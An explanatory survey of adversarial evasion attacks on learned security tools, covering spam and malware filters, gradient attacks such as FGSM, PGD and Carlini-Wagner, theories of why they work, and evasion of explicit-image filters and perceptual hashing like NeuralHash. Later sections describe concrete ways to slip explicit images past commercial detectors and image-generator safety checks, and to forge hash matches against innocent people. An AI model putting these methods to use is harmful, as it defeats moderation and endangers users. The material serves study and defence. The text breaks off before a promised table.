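# Adversarial examples against AI security tools: how altered images, sound, text and files evade learned filters, and what defences achieve

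## What is an adversarial example, and what is it used against?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a learned model gives a wrong output, even though the input keeps its meaning or function. The input may be a photograph, a voice recording, an email or a program file. A learned model uses rules that an algorithm derived from a large collection of examples with known answers, rather than rules written by hand. An evasion attack is an attempt to get an input past a security tool that uses such a model by altering the input once the tool is in use.

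Many security tools are now built around a learned classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Spam filters separate wanted mail from unwanted, and malware scanners separate harmful files from harmless ones. Moderation filters look for abuse, hate speech or forbidden images in what people post, and deepfake detectors estimate whether a picture, video or voice is synthetic. All these tools face adversaries who try to evade them. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that data-mining methods assume their data arise independently of the person analysing them. In spam or fraud detection, an adversary manipulates the data to get past the classifier, whose performance can fall quickly after deployment as the adversary learns to beat it.

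The altered input must keep its meaning or function, because a spammer gains nothing by getting an unreadable advertisement past a filter, and neither does an attacker whose malware no longer runs. Writers disagree on whether the change must also be small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, include smallness in the definition, which refers to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", a perturbation being the change made to the original input. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call it a misconception that the change must be minimal. They argue that minimal changes suit a study of how unstable a model is, but that a real attacker will change the input as much as the situation allows. That may be very little for a doctored photograph that must also get past a human moderator, and a great deal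 for a program file that nobody looks at.

Evasion alters the input to a trained model without changing the model, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data to produce a faulty model.

### From input to verdict

A learned security tool first turns the input into numbers called features. A digital image already consists of numbers, one or more for the brightness of each pixel. For an email, the tool might count how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs. For a PDF document, it might count the keywords that describe the file's internal structure. The model then combines the features into a single score. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes the usual last step, in which the tool compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block or allow the input.

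In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, and the classifier is then linear:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is a feature, each w is its learned weight, and b is a constant. Suppose a spam filter scores only three words and b is zero. "Prize" adds 3 to the score, "claim" adds 2, and "meeting" subtracts 2 because it appeared mostly in legitimate mail during training. The filter blocks any message that scores 4 or more. "Claim your prize" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" to the end lowers the score to 3, so the message gets through, and the recipient understands it just as well. Lowering the threshold to 3 would stop the altered message, but it would also block a school newsletter that mentions a prize once.

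Deep neural networks stack many layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step after each. Their scores are far more complicated, but a threshold still turns the score into a verdict. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the tool will miss some malicious inputs and flag some harmless ones. The share of harmless inputs it flags is its false positive rate.

At high volume, even a low error rate produces many errors. Suppose a mail service handles a million messages a day, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 990,000 harmless messages, so each day it misses 100 malicious messages and raises 990 false alarms. If evasion cuts detection to 50%, the filter misses 5,000 malicious messages, fifty times as many. False alarms stay at 990, so a count of complaints about lost mail would not reveal the problem. If the operator then lowers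 the threshold for flagging mail until the filter flags 1% of harmless messages, false alarms rise to 9,900 a day. Even if this restored detection to 99%, half of the flagged messages would be harmless, compared with one in eleven before the attack.

Lowering the threshold also might not restore detection. Biggio and colleagues observe that slightly adjusting the threshold is enough to catch an altered input that only just crosses it. A sensible attacker therefore pushes the score as far to the safe side as possible. In the three-word filter, adding "meeting" five times lowers the message's score from 5 to −5, and a threshold low enough to catch that would block almost everything.

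### What the attacker knows

How far an attacker can push the score depends partly on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they can read its parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training) and calculate which changes will move the score most. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this a very strong assumption in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. They also want to know how a defence performs against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of that defence.

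In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. In one type, called a query attack, the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to an input, submits it and keeps the changes that help. This is faster if the tool returns a score, but it can also work with only a "block" or "allow" answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That count assumes the service keeps answering, but an operator who notices a stream of near-identical inputs may cut the attacker off.

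Some guidance from the classifier seems to matter when choosing edits. In a small teaching study, *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact language model to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, swapping characters and adding extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the edits made the model classify a spam message as legitimate. They did not use the model's answers to choose the edits, so the result shows that the model tolerates some careless tampering, but not how it would fare against an attacker who searches for edits that work.

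An attacker who wants to avoid repeated queries can build a substitute model, use full white-box knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and then try them on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because models trained for the same task often share mistakes. The success rate varies widely. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images of handwritten digits until one model misclassified all of them, then tested the same images on five other models. Across all the pairings, the second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the images. The highest rate came from two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. For two neural networks of similar design, the rate was 7% or 20%, depending on which network the images were made to fool.

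The line between white-box and black-box attacks is blurred in practice. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the type of model and the features it uses but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli add that no attacker is completely ignorant. Anyone who attacks a malware scanner knows that it looks for malware, and must also find out what kind of evidence it uses. Extra code that never executes may mislead a scanner that inspects the file, but it will not affect one that runs the program and watches its behaviour.

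### How much the attacker may change

Tests of evasion need a rule about how much alteration counts as fair, since anyone can beat an image filter by replacing the forbidden image with a picture of a cat. The usual rule is a perturbation budget, a limit on the distance between the original and the altered input. Researchers measure that distance in several ways, each with its own symbol:

- The largest change to any single element (ℓ∞). With a budget of 0.1, no pixel may move by more than a tenth of the way from black to white.
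- The total squared change, or strictly its square root (ℓ2). With a budget of 3, the attacker may turn nine pixels from black to white, or shift every one of the 784 pixels in a small digit image by just over a tenth.
- The number of elements changed (ℓ0). With a budget of ten, the attacker may replace any ten words of an email, however drastically.

The choice of limit affects how the altered picture looks. A limit on the largest change or on the squared change usually spreads a faint disturbance across the whole picture, while attacks that concentrate on a few pixels leave visible specks, like grains of salt and pepper.

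The size of the budget affects the outcome even more. Hummel and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters. The budget limited how much the attack could change any one pixel. The network classified 98.63% of the unaltered test images correctly. An attack that refined each image over 20 steps reduced accuracy to 93.90% at a budget of 0.05, 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. The strength of the attack also matters. At a budget of 0.15, a faster, one-step attack left accuracy at 60.20%. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, because the classifier that is most accurate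 on unaltered inputs may be the first to fail as the budget grows.

These measures suit images better than most of what security tools handle. Adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a message, while a program may carry thousands of extra bytes and still run the same way. In their tests on PDF files, Biggio and colleagues counted the keywords added to a document. They allowed only additions because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it.

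### Where the research began

Evasion research grew up around spam. Early in 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming described how he had trained one filter to find words that would carry a message past another, as Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) relates. Dalvi and colleagues published their analysis the same year. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, followed in 2005; they objected that earlier work had given the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, and showed how to work out enough about a linear spam filter from the outside. (Vassilev and colleagues look back further still, to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li.)

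The filters in these studies were linear, and for some years people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed the low success rate to the detector's nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli, who recount the episode, think the attack was just one suited to linear classifiers.

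Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote a paper with Biggio and colleagues showing that a nonlinear score offers no protection in itself. The team's attack followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the features alters the score fastest, which works on nonlinear models as well as linear ones. They tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with the false positive rate held at 0.5%. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. A nonlinear one was somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much harder at first, because their score was so flat in places that the search had no gradient to follow. Once the team also steered the search towards the features of legitimate files, the attack evaded the networks too. Attackers who had to train a substitute model on just 100 files did almost as well as those with full knowledge of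 the detector. The test was small, and the detectors were simple by present standards.

Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar method in the same year while trying to understand what deep networks learn from images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. Biggio and Roli write that the team expected to see obvious changes to the objects or the background, but the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. One well-known image classifier labelled a series of unrelated pictures, each imperceptibly changed, as an ostrich. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" and drew so much attention that many later authors date the field from 2014, which Biggio and Roli consider ten years too late. Goodfellow and colleagues soon argued that the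 networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the old linear filters, whereas the first explanations had blamed the networks' nonlinearity.

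## Why can a change too small to notice alter a classifier's verdict?

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the simplest kind of classifier, a linear score like that of the three-word spam filter. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may move each input by at most ε (epsilon, the usual symbol for a limit on the largest change). The best they can do is raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. All the moves then push the score the same way, and together they shift it by

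shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where |w| is the size of a weight, ignoring its sign. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.01, or one hundredth of the way from black to white, each input contributes only 0.0005. With 1,000 inputs the shift is 0.5. With 100,000, about as many as in a colour picture 180 pixels square, it is 50, although no single pixel has moved any further.

Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If each of the 100,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.16. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs and still fail when all the small changes push the score in the same direction. Training on noisy images gives little protection against such attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, and it still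 misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

The arithmetic alone does not prove that real classifiers are vulnerable, because it keeps the weights at 0.05 as the number of inputs grows. If the weights shrank to 0.0005 for the larger picture, the shift would be 0.5 again. A shift also changes the verdict only if it is larger than the gap between the score and the threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white. The sign of each weight determined the pattern of changes, which looks like neither digit.

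### Calculating the change

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but its gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the model's loss. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the image to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

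x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number for each pixel value. The attacker runs the image through the network, works back through the layers to compute the gradient, keeps only the signs of its numbers and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of the matching sign. On a linear classifier with two classes, this gives exactly the worst-case pattern described above.

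In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The method also worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. A budget of 0.1 produced errors on 87.15% of the images, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

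The weakness of a single step is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method causes errors on about 63–69% of ImageNet pictures whether each pixel may change by up to 2 or 32 of the 255 brightness levels. The larger limit barely raises the error rate, probably because a long step in the initial direction overshoots.

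Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move each pixel by a small amount, α.
3. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or outside the range from black to white. The symbol Π stands for this correction.
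4. Repeat the second and third steps.

The 20-step attack that Hummel and colleagues ran on handwritten digits was of this kind.

No one can check every image within the budget, so it is hard to know whether the attack has found the worst one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not rule out a few isolated images with a much higher loss, but their result is a good reason to use the attack as a standard test.

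Both methods fix a budget and look for the most damage within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In the version that measures total squared change, the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖² is its total squared size, and f measures how far the model still is from giving the target label. To calculate f, take the highest score among all the other labels and subtract the target's score. If "panda" scores 9 and "gibbon", the target, scores 4, then f is 5, and the search has to bring it down to zero. An attacker who wants a safety margin can let the search continue until "gibbon" leads by a set amount, written κ (kappa).

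The constant c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the search barely changes the image and the label stays the same, but if it is too large, the search reaches the target label with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, gradually narrowing the range to find the smallest that worked, and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. To keep every pixel between black (0) and white (1), they wrote its value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays within that range for any w.

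Of the seven formulas they compared for f, the best led to perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the standard training loss. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so the training loss gives the search almost no guidance at the start and then changes abruptly. The raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities change more steadily.

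### Attacking without the gradient

An attacker who cannot read the target's parameters can run these calculations on a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images, so the examples cannot depend only on quirks of one training set. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to linearity, which they argued leads models trained for the same task to learn similar weights. If two models respond to the same pattern, a perturbation that adds that pattern will change both models' scores.

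Whether an adversarial example transfers also depends on how far it crosses the substitute's boundary between classes. Two models rarely have exactly the same boundary, so an image that only just fools the substitute may still fall on the correct side of the target's. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a larger κ when they wanted examples that would transfer.

Classifiers also share some errors that do not depend on small changes. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used random variation and selection to breed images that a classifier labelled confidently, although people could not recognise anything in them. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images bred for GoogLeNet. Even when the scores of three networks were averaged, the process produced images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

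That process needed only the networks' outputs, as does a query attack. If a service returns probabilities, the attacker can slightly change one pixel value, see how the probability of the correct label changes and so estimate one element of the gradient. Estimating the whole gradient once this way would take more than 268,000 queries for a colour picture 299 pixels square. Practical attacks use fewer queries by testing patterns that change many pixels together and keeping those that help. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) describes a trial on an online image-labelling service that used the highest probability among the three original labels in place of the loss. In one example, the attack lowered this probability until every label related to pandas disappeared from the results.

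If a service returns only a label, the attacker can use it to locate the boundary. They take an image that already receives the label they want and blend it with the original image they want to disguise. They can then find the blend at which the label switches by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. Testing small variations around it shows which way the boundary slopes, and the attacker can then move along the boundary towards the original image.

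### Rival explanations

The success of the fast gradient sign method is evidence that networks behave almost linearly, since a single straight step should not work well if the score curves sharply. Carlini and Wagner tested this more directly by following the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version, using the first 1,000 test images from each of two collections. The target label's score rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled, with a correlation above 0.9.

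*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. The networks it examines divide their inputs into many regions, and the score is exactly linear within each. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version share a region, but the paper found them in different regions. A step in the direction of the attack also crossed more boundaries than a step in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient. These results are compatible with the earlier evidence for linearity, because a score can change slope slightly at many boundaries and still be roughly linear overall. Networks are linear enough for simple attacks to work, but the strict version of the theory is wrong. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to patterns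 that people ignore.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are useful. In their terms, a feature is any quantity computed from an image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change the budget allows. Training rewards only usefulness. For example, a classifier might tell cats from dogs by two cues. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but varies so much (with a standard deviation of 1) that it gives the right answer only 84% of the time. A faint texture averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time. Training will favour the texture, but a change of just over 0.02 is usually enough to reverse its sign.

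To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled:

1. They took each picture in CIFAR-10, say of a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They made a small perturbation that led an ordinary network to label the picture "cat".
3. They stored the altered picture, which still looked like a dog, under the label "cat".
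4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With the wrong class chosen at random, it labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. Gabriel Goh later found that traces of the visible content could account for a small part of the accuracy in this version. A harder version avoids that problem by giving every picture in a class the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible content would then call every dog a cat, for example, yet accuracy was still 43.7%.

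The same theory accounts for transfer, since different networks would learn the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The better a design learned from them, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled a network of that design trained in the ordinary way.

However, not every adversarial example uses such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then repeated a test devised by Preetum Nakkiran, using perturbations designed to fool one network without affecting others trained in the same way. New networks trained on those pictures scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. The paper calls these examples "adversarial bugs" because they exploit quirks of one network.

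To find out how common the bugs are, they compared the average output of four similar networks before and after each successful attack. If the change had less than a tenth of the effect of swapping in a real picture of the target class, it had barely touched the features those networks share. The proportion of such cases fell steeply as the budget grew:

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Successful attacks that barely affected the other networks |
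|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Bugs thus account for most successes at the smallest budget and almost none at the largest. They are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images built to avoid transfer, the attacked network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of them, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time after the same changes. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore needs perturbations that use shared features, which usually requires a larger budget.

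Researchers still dispute how much of this weakness the features explain. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks, and a classifier trained on it in the ordinary way was fairly robust. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the new classifier kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, while the resistant network kept 61.6% at the larger budget. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) treats a gap of this kind as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a classifier robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that the new classifier still finds fragile features in the filtered pictures.

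#### Geometry and the amount of data

Other theories attribute the weakness to the number of inputs rather than to what a network learns. For example, a rule might label pictures made of random black and white pixels "light" if more than half the pixels are white. With 100 pixels, the number of white ones typically differs from half by about 5, so changing about 5% of the pixels is enough to change the label. With a million pixels, the typical difference is about 500, or 0.05%. Almost every picture is close to the boundary between labels, relative to its size, because it has so many pixels.

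Real photographs are far from random, so this shows only how the effect could arise. However, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) ran experiments on a range of network designs, including some built to resist attacks, and found adversarial examples easier to construct as the number of inputs grew. The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that most convolutional networks, a standard design for images, are vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

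The number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation, though. The filtered pictures of Ilyas and colleagues had as many pixels as the originals, yet ordinary training on them gave a more robust classifier. People also recognise large photographs without being misled by these perturbations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a version of the geometric theory that is consistent with both facts. It considers the set of all images that a network would assign to a class such as "gibbon", most of which look nothing like a gibbon. If this set extends in very many directions, some part of it will pass close to almost any photograph. A robust network would need a set that extends in far fewer directions. The paper also considers whether networks fail only on images unlike any natural photograph. It rejects this as a full explanation because other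 researchers have found adversarial examples among natural-looking images too.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018 that classifiers may be vulnerable because they are trained on too little data. In their theoretical model, learning a classifier that withstands perturbations requires many more examples than learning one that is only accurate on unaltered inputs. An older and different idea, that networks memorise chance patterns in a small training set, fits poorly with the evidence. Szegedy and colleagues' examples also fooled networks trained on separate data, and the features in the relabelling experiment worked on new photographs. But a network could have enough data to find every useful feature and too little to learn which ones remain reliable under attack. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their results leave this possibility open.

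#### Features that share space

Two 2025 papers look for the cause in how networks store what they learn. A layer that outputs 512 numbers can keep 512 features entirely separate, each in its own direction. If only a few features are active at a time, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that calculates 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

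Overlap causes interference, because each active feature slightly activates its neighbours. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a network can learn to ignore small amounts of interference. For example, if each active feature adds 0.05 to the signal for "gibbon" and the network ignores any signal below 0.5, a natural photograph that activates four of these features adds only 0.2 and has no effect. If an attacker finds a pattern that activates twenty, it adds 1.0, and the network responds even though the picture contains nothing like a gibbon. Earlier researchers had demonstrated this mechanism in toy models.

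Superposition cannot be the only mechanism. The linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had only one direction, so nothing could overlap with it, yet the attack still raised its error rate to 99%. Superposition may explain why deep networks have more weaknesses than their useful features alone would create. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a theoretical study, gives a related account in which an attack adds to the input a feature already stored in the network's weights. The study also suggests why larger networks are often more robust, which does not conflict with the finding that larger inputs make attacks easier.

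The relabelling experiment gives the firmest support to the theory that classifiers rely on useful but fragile features, at least for image classifiers and for all but the smallest perturbation budgets. The linear calculation explains how a network can add up many faint features into a confident error, and the number of inputs affects how faint each feature can be.

### What people can and cannot see

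"Imperceptible" usually means that a perturbation stays within a numerical limit, but such limits only roughly match what people see. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes many of its pixel values considerably, though hardly anyone would notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the usual measures matches human perception perfectly, and they chose theirs because earlier work had used them.

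It is hard to dispute that the smallest changes are too small to notice. The panda perturbation was smaller than the steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the more precise numbers fed into the network, and that it would not change the stored picture. A viewer therefore could not have seen the difference, but an attacker could not have sent it in an ordinary image file. Carlini and Wagner rounded their altered images to values that a file can hold and still made Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, misclassify pictures by changing each value by no more than one step out of 255.

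Many published results involve changes that are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel of a handwritten digit to move by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves an obvious grey pattern. They argued that the classifier should still read the digit correctly because people can do so easily, even though they notice the change.

Experiments suggest that human vision is also somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Researchers have altered a picture of a dog so that both computers and people took it for a cat, and a 2019 study found that people could guess how a machine would label adversarial images. However, people who can see something in an altered image when asked may still not notice the alteration unprompted.

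## How do altered images and recordings get past filters?

The attacker's purpose determines how visible an alteration to a picture or recording can be. Some blur does little harm to a pornographic advertisement if viewers can still recognise what it shows, but an attacker passing off a synthetic portrait as a photograph has to avoid visible damage.

### Filters for explicit images

A filter for explicit images is usually a classifier that scores each picture for nudity or sexual activity. To find out how advertisers got past such filters, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (*Stealthy Porn*, 2019) collected about four million images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content. Their program for finding the disguised advertisements first looked for text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell people where to go. It then located each person in the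 picture and classified that region separately, because advertisers who hide everything sexual lose their audience.

The program found 4,353 pornographic advertisements that had got past at least one of four well-known filters, including Google's and Yahoo's. In a check on 500 hand-labelled pictures, it was right about 91% of those it flagged. The disguises were crude, and many pictures combined several. Nearly half contained added noise, 35% had something covering part of the image, 25% were at an angle and 19% were blurry. All four filters missed 35.6% of the pictures, but that figure overstates how often the filters failed in general, because the study left out any picture that all four had caught.

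Yuan and colleagues then applied similar changes to 250 ordinary explicit pictures. Turning a picture by 45 degrees hid it from the Google and Yahoo filters much better than turning it by 90 or 180 degrees, perhaps because the training pictures included few odd angles. A green tint worked better than a red one, which suggests that the filters relied partly on skin colour. The advertisers did not need calculated perturbations, because the filters failed on pictures that looked unlike their training data.

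The team also searched for pictures with imperceptible perturbations that got past all four filters, and found none. To check that their program could detect such pictures, they made 200 with Carlini and Wagner's method, and it detected 196. Simple methods also worked against commercial filters tested in the same period. According to *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), random noise could defeat the pornography detectors sold by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and one attack got 54% of its images past Microsoft's.

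More recent work shows that faint, calculated perturbations also get past commercial filters. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, had only black-box access to the systems they attacked, so they used a transfer attack with several public CLIP models as substitutes. CLIP models learn from pictures paired with captions, and they convert each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The attack adjusted an explicit picture until its embedding was close to that of a harmless picture, such as one of a teddy bear. It could change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

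The team started with ten explicit pictures. Two commercial detection services had flagged all ten, with average confidence above 98%, and three image generators had rejected every request to redraw them as cartoons. They made ten altered versions of each picture, using five dolls and five teddy bears as targets. Neither detection service flagged any of the 100 results. The image generators accepted most of them:

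| Image generator | Accepted, doll as target | Accepted, teddy bear as target |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro | 100% | 84% |
| GPT 5.4 Image 2 | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 94% | 70% |

The cartoons were still explicit. Zhang and colleagues think that the safety check depends on the embedding, which the attack had changed, while the part that draws the new picture works from the visible content. The exact rates are uncertain because the 100 pictures came from only ten originals, but all ten had failed the same checks.

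The wider study covered six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The explicit-image test did not include them, but another experiment suggests why evading a filter is comparatively easy. The team altered photographs of celebrities to resemble other celebrities and asked four of the models who was in them. (GPT and Claude decline to identify people.) The models named the intended person in only 22–54% of cases, but they failed to name the real one in 84–96%, and an attacker needs only this second kind of error to evade a filter.

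The attack was weaker on pictures with prominent text, because these models read text well. To disguise medicine packets, the team had to let each pixel value change by up to 32 steps instead of 8. An advertisement that displays a web address may therefore be harder to disguise in this way than a photograph without text.

### Matching against known images

Platforms also search for particular pictures already identified as illegal, especially child sexual abuse material. They compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each picture and compare it with a list of hashes of known images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so saving the file again would be enough to avoid a match. A perceptual hash changes only gradually, so a resized or slightly edited copy gets a similar hash.

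The system therefore needs a rule for how similar two hashes must be. If h(x) is the hash of a new picture and h(xᵢ) the hash of a picture on the list, the system flags the new picture when

d(h(x), h(xᵢ)) ≤ T

for any picture on the list. Here d is usually the number of bits that differ and T is the distance threshold. A low threshold misses more altered copies, while a high one flags more unrelated pictures.

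Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021, used a neural network to compute the hash. The system was meant to scan photographs on a user's device before they reached Apple's iCloud storage, an arrangement known as client-side scanning. It worked in three steps:

1. Resize the picture to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. Run it through a neural network that converts it into 128 numbers.
3. Calculate 96 different weighted sums of those numbers, and record a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each of the others.

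Each of the 96 bits is thus the output of a small linear classifier. Because the system ran on the device, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues could extract the network from a Mac and attack it with full knowledge of its parameters (*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, 2021). Their main attack changed the hash of every one of 10,000 ordinary photographs, after about five gradient steps on average. That test counted a change to a single bit as a success, which is enough only if the system requires an exact match. However, the attack also succeeded on every photograph when it had to change more than half the bits, and the pictures still looked much like the originals.

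A second attack produced false matches. The researchers hashed 20,580 pictures of dogs to stand in for the list of illegal images, then altered unrelated photographs until each one's hash exactly matched a hash on the list. This worked for 90.81% of the photographs, though some had noticeable patches of colour. An attacker could send such pictures to an innocent person to get that person flagged, or circulate enough of them to overwhelm the staff who review matches.

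NeuralHash resisted some ordinary edits better than others. Moderate JPEG compression changed about 2% of the hash's bits on average, but rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5%, and shifting it by 32 pixels in both directions changed about 11%. Struppek and colleagues suspect that Apple trained the network mainly on colour changes.

#### Missed matches and false matches

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) found that raising the threshold did little to prevent evasion of five perceptual hashing algorithms. They assumed that the attacker could compute the hash of any picture but did not know how the algorithm worked. In 10,000 attacks on each algorithm, they failed to evade a match only once, even though they also tried thresholds too high for practical use. PDQ, a 256-bit hash published by Facebook, seemed to require the most visible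 changes.

For one variant of the pHash algorithm, researchers could calculate exactly how much more an attacker must change a picture when the threshold rises. This variant shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and measures how strongly it contains each of 64 coarse patterns of light and dark. A perturbation moves the hash by at most its own size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and by exactly that much if it is made up only of those patterns. At a threshold of 1.6, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of size 1.6, which spread over 1,024 pixels is 0.05 per pixel, or a twentieth of the range from black to white. At a threshold of 0.6, it would be about 0.02 per pixel.

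The attacker's cost thus rises in proportion to the threshold, but false matches rise much faster. Jain and colleagues estimated how many harmless pictures a system would flag each day on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. They assumed a list of 100,000 known images:

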